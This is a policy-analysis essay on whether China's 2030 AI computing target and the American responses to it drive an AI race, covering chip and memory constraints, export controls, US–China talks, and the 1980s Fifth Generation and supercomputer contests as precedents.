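The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had slightly more computing power than China's official national total. China's goal for 2030 is less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. The Nvidia figure may be somewhat high because it counts the newest chips at their 4-bit speed, but the comparison would hold even if the figure were much lower.

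The world total has grown quickly since then, by 2.6 times in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. At that pace it will reach about 52 million by the end of 2026, with perhaps 37 million in the United States. China's 2030 goal would equal about a fifth of that world total and a little over a quarter of the American total.

By 2030 it would be a much smaller fraction. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

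Even if companies added only as much AI computing power each year as in 2026, the world would have about 180 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. If China only met its target, its 9.9 million would be between 5% and 6% of that total, a smaller share than it had in 2025. The target makes little sense as a plan for overtaking the United States, though China could exceed it.

### Memory in China, electricity in the United States

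China's supply of chips makes the target look harder to meet than its recent growth suggested. From September 2026 to the end of 2030, China needs to add about 7.3 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7 million a year. Huawei will make about 880,000 in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI expects even Huawei's production to depend partly on foreign parts that are running out.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. Of the roughly 1.5 million chips Huawei will make that year, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM, and half will use a slower kind of memory that limits them mainly to one stage of inference.

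SMIC's processors are a less immediate limit than memory. Because SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC does for Nvidia. But SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of these weaker processors a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei. The processors are of little use for AI without memory to go with them.

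If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, where Chinese memory factories expand very quickly, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, which would exceed the whole national target in a single year. Whether China reaches 9,800 EFLOPS may therefore depend more on a few memory factories than on what local governments do about data centres.

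Imports could also determine whether China meets the target. A rule that Washington adopted in January 2026 could allow China to buy up to a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so a million of them would supply about a tenth of the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers sales of three million, which would exceed everything China had installed by September 2026.

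These shortages weaken the case that a target adds capacity, which is the first step in the causal chain. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei can't meet demand even in China. When buyers already want more chips than exist, a target increases the supply only if it also increases memory production or imports.

China, by contrast, has plenty of electricity. According to the software company NineTwoThree, it added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. The figures aren't directly comparable, since solar panels produce nothing at night, but the difference is large. Yew and Wen (2026) write in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this power supply could help China narrow the gap.

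Weaker chips use more power for the same amount of computing. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's data centres use about 1.1. At Horinger's efficiency, 9.9 million H100-equivalents would need around 21 gigawatts. China could supply that much power more easily than it could obtain the chips.

Companies in the United States can buy the chips but may have to wait for a grid connection, though this has not stopped them so far. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. Money may also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

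### How many months behind

The third link in the chain is that more computing power brings AI advances sooner. If computing power were all that mattered, Chinese models should be well over a year behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company needs about 17 months to grow sevenfold, which is roughly the gap between the American and Chinese shares. (The calculation is log 7.2 divided by log 4, or 1.4 years.)

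The measured lag in AI models is much shorter. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more in 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts three to six months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best model with freely downloadable weights in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates Chinese models as level with those of the G7 and its partners, but rates chips and cloud computing as clear Western strengths. Such comparisons can cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would miss any lead that a company keeps to itself.

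National totals exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese developers, because companies train the models and each country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. China has more than two million, so a shortage of chips for one large training run is unlikely to be holding it back.

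Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing power on experiments rather than final training runs. A company that follows can skip many of those experiments because it can learn from published papers and released products. This is probably one of the main reasons the lag behind the leader is so short.

Scarcity may also have led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted toward compressing models and running them efficiently after the American export controls of 2022. Around the dates of new restrictions, Chinese programmers also turned to open models more than American programmers did. The timing is consistent with an effect of the controls, but the growing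 use of chatbots would have encouraged more efficient models even without them. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made to comply with the controls.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which doesn't appear in China's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so wide that the true amount is effectively unknown. A South China Morning Post report, relayed by ServerNews (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, puts the figure at 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding 1 million to the 2.6 million at home would account for about three months of the lag at OpenAI's pace. That would leave 14 months to explain, twice the lag Epoch AI measured in cybersecurity. At 9 million, rented chips could explain nearly all of the difference.

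Anthropic, an American developer, also points to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. Still, distillation would fit the pattern of a follower staying close behind without catching up, since the method needs a stronger model to copy.

Computing power still matters. Brookings describes Chinese developers, especially start-ups, as short of it, partly because of export controls and partly because they lack money. AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60% more expensive in China, and that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. If these estimates are right, the difference in spending matters more than the difference in price, although companies may also spend less because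 they aren't allowed to buy the chips they want.

Chip quality matters too. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This problem may be fading. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that by August 2026, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

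A larger stock of chips also brings benefits that a comparison of the best models doesn't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would soon match American models but argued that the United States would still gain more from AI, because it could use far more computing power across its economy.

The extra capacity from a national target would probably speed up Chinese AI only slightly. In a hypothetical case, a target raises China's 2030 total by about 22%, from 8,000 to 9,800 EFLOPS. A leading Chinese developer that got its full share of the increase would gain less than two months at the pace at which OpenAI has been growing. While American developers are ahead, that gain would shorten China's lag. It would bring the most advanced AI closer only if American developers learned something new from the Chinese models, which researchers at American companies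 already study, or if they or their government sped up in response.

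## How Washington and Beijing have responded to each other

The second link in the causal chain is that the rival responds to a target. Most of the relevant decisions, and the reasons officials gave for them, are public. The table shows whether officials cited the other country's computing capacity and whether the decision was already under way. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence because officials can hide their motives or cite a rival to justify policies they already wanted.

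| Date | Decision | Rival's capacity in the stated reasons | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | American controls on AI chips | Supercomputing and AI ambitions | Partly |
| 9 October 2023 | China's 300 EFLOPS plan | None | Yes, target set in 2021 |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter American controls | China's access to chips | Yes, for months |
| January 2025 | Stargate data centres | None, only rivalry in general | Yes, building began in 2024 |
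| July 2025 | American AI Action Plan | China's electricity grid | Yes, ordered in January |
| January 2026 | American rule easing H200 sales | Yes, as something to keep below America's | Yes, announced in December |
| September 2026 | China's 9,800 EFLOPS plan | None, only rivalry in general | Yes, part of a five-year cycle |
| November 2026 | American rule on remote access | China's access through other countries | Yes, bill already in Congress |

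### The chip controls and the plan of October 2023

The first broad American controls on AI chips were partly a response to Chinese computing. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued them on 7 October 2022, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler said that China had poured resources into supercomputing and wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That date comes from a 2017 plan by China's State Council. An American official has therefore used a published Chinese goal to justify a restriction, but that goal didn't specify an amount of computing power. Kendler didn't mention the 300 EFLOPS target, although China had already published it.

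Military uses of AI were at least as important to the decision. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A government with that policy would restrict sales whether China's target was 200 EFLOPS or 400.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The measure of calculating speed, total processing performance, multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. Multiplying by the number of bits cancels most of the apparent gain in speed from using shorter numbers, which China's targets do not correct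 for.

Nvidia got around the rule by slowing the connection between chips. Its A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, so Nvidia could sell it to China. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

The update of 17 October 2023 closed this gap. According to a trade-law summary, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, it kept the 2022 licensing requirements, changed the technical thresholds and added measures against circumvention, including a licence requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

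Washington's update to its AI chip rules came eight days after China's computing plan, but it can't have been a reply to the plan. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that US officials were considering tighter limits on AI chips, and Reuters reported on 2 October that Washington had told Beijing to expect the update that month. The rule also runs to hundreds of pages and includes responses to public comments on the 2022 version. China's plan was not a reply to Washington's warning either, since its main target dated from 2021.

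### Coincidence and shared causes

Washington and Beijing each make many decisions about chips and data centres, so their decisions will sometimes fall close together by chance, and someone looking for suspicious timing will probably find it. Suppose Washington takes a significant step once every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one step in the eight days after a given Chinese announcement is 1 − e^(−8/60), or about 12%. With five separate Chinese announcements, the chance that at least one is followed this quickly is about 49%.

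The order of events can also hide a real effect when a response comes before the rule that caused it. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory chips before the American controls of December 2024 because they expected those controls.

Shared causes are harder to rule out than coincidence. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 made large models look valuable to companies in both countries at about the same time, and would have led them to buy more chips even if neither country had paid attention to the other. Cheaper chips and better training methods could have the same effect.

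Countries outside the contest are also planning large AI computing sites, which suggests that much of the building in the United States and China would have happened without their rivalry. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites. In May the United Arab Emirates announced an enormous AI campus with American companies. The comparison is rough because European leaders talk about catching up with both powers, so rivalry plays some part there too.

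The evidence that Washington responds to Beijing is much stronger for chip export controls than for data centre construction. The controls single out particular countries, which enthusiasm for AI in both the US and China does not explain well. But Washington imposed them in response to what China might do with advanced chips, not in response to a Chinese target.

### Stargate, DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

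On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. At the event, Trump called China a competitor. In its own announcement, OpenAI promised that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, create jobs and contribute to national security, but it did not mention China. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, so Stargate was partly a new name and a larger budget for work already under way.

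DeepSeek had released its R1 model one day before the announcement, too late to have prompted it. The American reaction came a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and Trump called the Chinese model a wake-up call for American industry.

Americans were alarmed at how little computing power DeepSeek seemed to have used. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed fewer chips, American companies might have ordered too many. The companies disagreed. Meta kept to the $60–65 billion in capital spending for 2025 that it had announced shortly before the market fell. In early February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that cheaper AI would increase total demand. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam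 engines led Britain to burn more coal.

The episode shows that a Chinese model can provoke a strong American response without any news about Chinese computing capacity. It is less clear whether the response led to more data centres. On 3 January, before R1 was released, Microsoft had already announced $80 billion of spending for its 2025 financial year, and the other companies' plans continued an earlier trend.

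In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which Trump had called for that January in an executive order on American dominance in AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, compares the plan with China's current national five-year plan in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He finds that both plans present AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development. The American plan relies more on deregulation and the Chinese plan more on the state.

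The Action Plan cites China's electricity capacity as a reason to build, contrasting the rapid expansion of China's grid with the stagnation of American energy capacity since the 1970s. It does not cite China's 300 EFLOPS target, which was due the year the plan was published and would have been an obvious figure to use.

American officials thus appear to have rarely cited China's computing targets directly when explaining their main decisions. Hearings and company submissions may mention the targets more often, but confirming that would take a systematic search. Congress does talk about computing as a race. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", on American strengths in computing and innovation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely,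 and a Chinese target for domestic capacity has little bearing on a race defined that way.

### What companies tell officials and investors

American AI companies often cite China's electricity supply when they ask the government for help. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. OpenAI called the difference an "electron gap" and urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year. Anthropic had made a similar comparison in July, in a report that asked for faster permits and grid connections. Both companies cited power plants China had already built, which are harder to dismiss than a plan for 2030.

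Companies in the same industry mostly talk about customers when they address investors. When Amazon announced its 2025 spending, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of it was investment in AI for the company's cloud business and called it a sign of strong demand. Microsoft told investors that it did not have enough data-centre capacity to serve its customers.

The explanation companies give investors is probably closer to their main motive. Shareholders and lenders pay for these data centres, and they would lose money if the companies built them only to keep up with Beijing. Companies benefit most from invoking China when they need something only a government can give, such as a permit, federal land or a tax credit.

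Fear of China could still bring American capacity online sooner if it persuades officials to approve a power line a year earlier, even when the company wants that capacity for purely commercial reasons. Trump has backed this kind of support. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he favoured rapid construction of data centres despite nearby residents' concerns, on the same day that he and company leaders agreed to voluntary safety standards.

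The size of this effect is unknown, and national spending totals can't reveal it because they don't separate the two motives. A researcher could instead compare approval times for projects whose backers cited competition with China with those for similar projects whose backers did not.

### Chip sales to China since 2025

Washington has not steadily tightened its chip controls, which it should have done if it were responding to China's growing capacity. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock. In July the administration said it would allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

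In May 2025 the administration also decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era policy that would have limited exports of AI chips to much of the world (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*). The 2023 licence requirement for supplying Chinese-headquartered companies stayed in force, and in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it applied even outside China.

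In January 2026 Washington loosened its controls further, as it had announced in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the old threshold. The H200's is about 15,800.

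This rule contains the clearest reference to China's computing capacity in any of these American decisions. The bureau says the rule's conditions are meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The rule lets China buy more chips, and the comparison does not mention any Chinese target.

One condition caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Americans have bought two million H200s, China can buy at most one million. The allowance grows when American companies buy more of that model and stops growing when they move on to newer ones. Sellers must also show that exports would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity needed for American customers.

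AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could license, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. Bessent has a political interest in making the policy look harmless. Still, a US limit that once seemed likely to determine how many foreign chips China gets may now matter less than what Beijing lets its companies buy.

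In November 2026, Washington tightened its controls again by restricting remote access to American chips. Previously, a Chinese company could rent these chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing controls. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

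Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify the users of their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements. Foreign estimates of how much computing power China rents vary so widely that nobody can say how much it will lose under the rule.

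Other events explain the timing of the American response better than China's 9,800 EFLOPS target, published about two months earlier. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access. Since 2024, the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The affair became a scandal in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Tang also reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

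China's official computing capacity more than doubled in the year to September 2026, and during that year Washington made it easier for Chinese buyers to get one of Nvidia's strongest chips. A trade truce, Nvidia's wish to sell and evidence that export controls were being evaded explain the changes in US rules better than China's computing totals do.

### How Beijing answered the controls

The evidence that Beijing has responded to Washington is stronger than the evidence of the reverse. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's forum that American controls have pushed Beijing to get more out of the chips it already has. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, pursues this by continuing work on a national network that sends computing tasks to underused data centres, bringing local construction under closer central control, and encouraging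 organisations to move to public cloud services instead of running their own servers.

Schaefer explains that the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, because the remaining problems are engineering problems, but it can directly influence how the country uses its data centres. She also describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet targets, often without regard for demand or power supply, which is further evidence that targets add capacity. But the chip shortage seems to have made Beijing less tolerant of such construction.

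China's other main response has been to develop its domestic chip industry. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, writes in the same forum that the new national plan puts more weight on self-reliance than the previous one, which China drafted before the broad controls. The plan calls for breakthroughs in key technologies and closer coordination between makers of chips, models and cloud services. Chinese banks have also increased lending to technology companies, and some are aiming for growth of about 30%. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money. China is short of chips, so the ban gives up computing power now in order to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic producers.

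China's five-year plans had already made technological self-reliance a priority before the US imposed its October 2022 export controls. In February 2022, Beijing had also launched a programme to send computing work from the crowded east to data centres in the west. The controls probably made both policies more urgent and harder to abandon.

The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new national plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The controls and the boom in large models both came between the two plans, and either could explain much of the increase. According to Triolo, the new plan also mentions exploring the development of AGI, which the computing plans do not.

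Jin and colleagues compared Chinese and American programmers around major American policy events. The weekly number of copies that programmers made of open language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States. A worldwide surge of interest in AI should have raised both numbers, so the comparison helps rule out some shared causes. It doesn't rule out causes that affect only China, such as a popular new Chinese model released in the same weeks. The results also cover only programmers' activity, which may be a poor guide to how many data centres the state builds.

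The controls' effects on which chips China buys and how it uses them seem clearer than their effect on its total computing power. In the short run, they probably reduced that total, because Chinese companies could not buy as many good chips as they wanted. In the long run, they could increase it if guaranteed demand helps Chinese chip and memory factories expand sooner than they otherwise would. In that case, controls meant to slow China down would have helped create the industry it needs to meet its 2030 target.

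### The talks of 2026

The two governments have also tried to manage their competition through talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two agreements and mentions no limits on development.

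On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Trump played down the cooperation, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he preferred not to work with China on the technology because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Three days later he rejected working with Xi on governing AI, saying it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

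House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that heavy regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China". Trump's argument against slowing down rests instead on the United States being far ahead. Because politicians can cite either an American lead or a Chinese threat as a reason not to slow down, it is doubtful that a smaller Chinese target would have changed American policy.

Rivalry with China still appears to matter for regulation. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes competition with China as central to Trump's refusal to accept a coordinated slowdown, even though the heads of leading American AI companies were asking for one. But people who oppose regulation for other reasons also find the China argument useful, so its popularity doesn't show how many opponents it persuaded.

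In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US–China talks would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the talks came with no commitment to slow development. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how this would work. At the same summit, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

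None of these agreements limits computing power. Either country can build as many data centres as it likes, train models of any size and keep its targets. That same week, Washington acted alone to restrict computing power through the remote-access rule, which applies only to China and a few other countries. A mutual limit would need a common way of counting chips.

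## Earlier national computing programmes and their rivals' replies

In October 1981 Japan announced that it would build a new kind of computer for AI, and the United States and Britain replied with programmes of their own. In 2013 China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, and the United States blocked the chips for its upgrade and planned a faster machine. Both contests are old enough that most of their results are clear, and some officials in the first have explained their real motives. The two cases offer evidence on whether a rival's computing goal leads a government to spend more, whether the technology then arrives sooner, and whether anyone becomes less careful.

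### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry called its project the Fifth Generation because engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth was to use many processors at once and run on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given a list of parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can identify the grandparents without further instructions. The ministry wanted 100 million to 1 billion of these logical steps per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the roughly 100,000 a typical workstation managed.

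The project ran from 1982 to 1994 and cost a little under 57 billion yen (about $320 million). Each year it cost less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research. The ministry planned no commercial product, shared its results with foreign researchers and invited Britain to take part. One aim was to answer the accusation that Japan only copied other countries' inventions.

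The researchers built five working parallel machines and made advances in logic programming. But ordinary workstations soon outperformed the specialised machines, which hardly anyone wanted to buy.

### How American officials used the Japanese threat

The main American reply was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, proposed the programme in September 1982 at a cost of $648–730 million over six years. According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme (Roland and Shiman, 2002), Kahn justified the money by citing competition with Japan. He expected Japan to spend five times as much as the United States on the relevant kinds of AI, and pointed out that it had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade.

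This forecast was badly wrong. Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, roughly three times the cost of the Japanese project it was meant to counter.

Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, both visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still warned Congress about the Japanese threat. He later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

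Congress needed little persuading. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had published a book warning that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning in testimony. In April 1983 a senior congressional staff member, Anthony Battista, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and should ask for much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

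By contrast, the executive summary of DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justifies the programme by military needs and new technical opportunities, and doesn't mention Japan. The programme was to fund a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. According to *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, these were intended to appeal to the army, air force and navy respectively.

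Because of this gap between the plan and the lobbying, a researcher who read only DARPA's summary in 1983 would have wrongly concluded that Japan had nothing to do with Strategic Computing. American officials have rarely cited China's targets in public, but those targets could likewise play a larger part in private conversations than in published documents.

Congress would probably have approved some of the $1 billion without Japan. Kahn thought that budget cuts in the 1970s had left computer research underfunded and that several technologies were ready for a concerted effort. President Reagan was also raising military spending, particularly on defence research. Roland and Shiman treat Japan as one of several causes, alongside Reagan's plans, Kahn's ambitions and Kahn's working relationship with Cooper, but they say that many in Congress found Japan's computers more alarming than the Soviet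 Union.

A group of American companies also responded, forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in January 1983 to share the cost of long-term research. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million a year. Its best-known project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down everyday common sense in a form computers could use. The US government encouraged MCC but did not run it, because some members disliked the paperwork and interference that came with government money.

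### Britain's Alvey programme

Britain's reply was the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who chaired the committee that proposed it. Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, wrote that the government had set up his committee in response to the Japanese programme. The minister who appointed the committee gave a slightly different reason in July 1982, when he told Parliament that British support for this kind of technology was "rather fragmentary" and that the technology was likely to become very important to the industry (Hansard, 1982). Both accounts can be true, since the Japanese announcement seems to have made British officials notice an existing weakness.

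As the programme got under way, people continued to link it to Japan. In a House of Lords debate in January 1984, a speaker said that Japan's project had "marked a new epoch" in information technology (Hansard, 1984). A member of the team that evaluated Alvey recalled in Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that people saw Japan's work on parallel computing as a threat to British industry.

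The programme had £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). This was a large increase over the £55 million scheme that, according to the minister's 1982 answer, gave some support to the same field. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* credits a government report with breaking a deadlock in which disputes between departments, and hostility between university and industrial researchers, had kept Britain from matching American and Japanese efforts.

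The clearest success of Britain's Alvey programme was getting companies and universities to work together. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the Japanese project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Before it, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country. Alvey did less to help Britain compete with Japan. In 1990 Japan's Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

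### What the replies of the 1980s changed

The United States and Britain both increased their spending on computing. DARPA added the Strategic Computing money to its existing computing budget instead of moving funds from other projects, and Alvey was the largest programme of its kind Britain had ever had. Japan's announcement was not the only cause in either country, but the people involved cited it as a cause, and the funding followed within two years.

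The evidence for faster technical progress is mixed. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the promised machine intelligence. The military cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, largely because computer vision and expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) did not improve enough. But speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and a logistics planning tool called DART was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that admirers said it had repaid everything the programme spent on AI.

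The extra money may therefore have brought a few technologies forward by some years, but it couldn't speed up the ones furthest from working. It also didn't last, because automatic budget cuts hit DARPA in 1986 and 1987 and disappointment with AI led to one of the funding slumps that researchers call AI winters. A race may therefore increase funding in its first years partly at the expense of later years.

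There is less evidence that caution weakened. Critics did raise the issue, above all Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded in the early 1980s over fears of computers in nuclear war. They argued that DARPA was building "killer robots" and that no program complex enough to run a missile defence would be free of errors. In its own plan, DARPA expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems for missile defence, but its reason was the speed of nuclear missiles, not Japan's computers.

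Two respected engineers on an official advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, also doubted that AI was ready for the tasks DARPA had chosen. They objected mainly that the programme would waste money and talent, but it went ahead. The vehicles they doubted never worked well enough for the armed forces to use, so no one had to decide whether to deploy a dangerous system before Japan did.

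The Japanese threat helped loosen US antitrust law. In 1984 Congress cut by two-thirds the damages that companies doing joint research could face under that law, and by 1991 more than 173 research groups had registered under the new rules. A foreign computing project can therefore help change regulation at home, though these rules protected competition rather than safety.

Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, describes the episode as an AI arms race that lasted more than a decade and draws lessons for the United States and China. Several governments spent more because of what Japan had announced, but there is little sign that Japan raised its own spending in reply, so the term "arms race" fits the first round better than what followed. The rivals also exchanged visits. Managers of the Japanese project spent several days in Britain in October 1985, after a group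 led by the Alvey programme had visited the project (Hansard, 1985).

### The contest over the fastest supercomputers

Thinking Machines, one of the companies DARPA supported, built computers from large numbers of simple processors. In June 1993 one of its machines topped the first TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that researchers have published twice a year since. The list ranks machines by how quickly they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, so one EFLOPS on this test is much harder to reach than one EFLOPS in China's 16-bit statistics.

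The table shows the machines that held first place between late 2012 and the end of 2024. A petaflop is a thousandth of an EFLOPS.

| First place from | Machine | Country | Petaflops | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Titan | United States | 17.6 | AMD, Nvidia |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 | Intel |
| June 2016 | TaihuLight | China | 93.0 | Chinese |
| June 2018 | Summit | United States | 122 | IBM, Nvidia |
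| June 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 416 | Fujitsu |
| May 2022 | Frontier | United States | 1,102 | AMD |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | United States | 1,742 | AMD |

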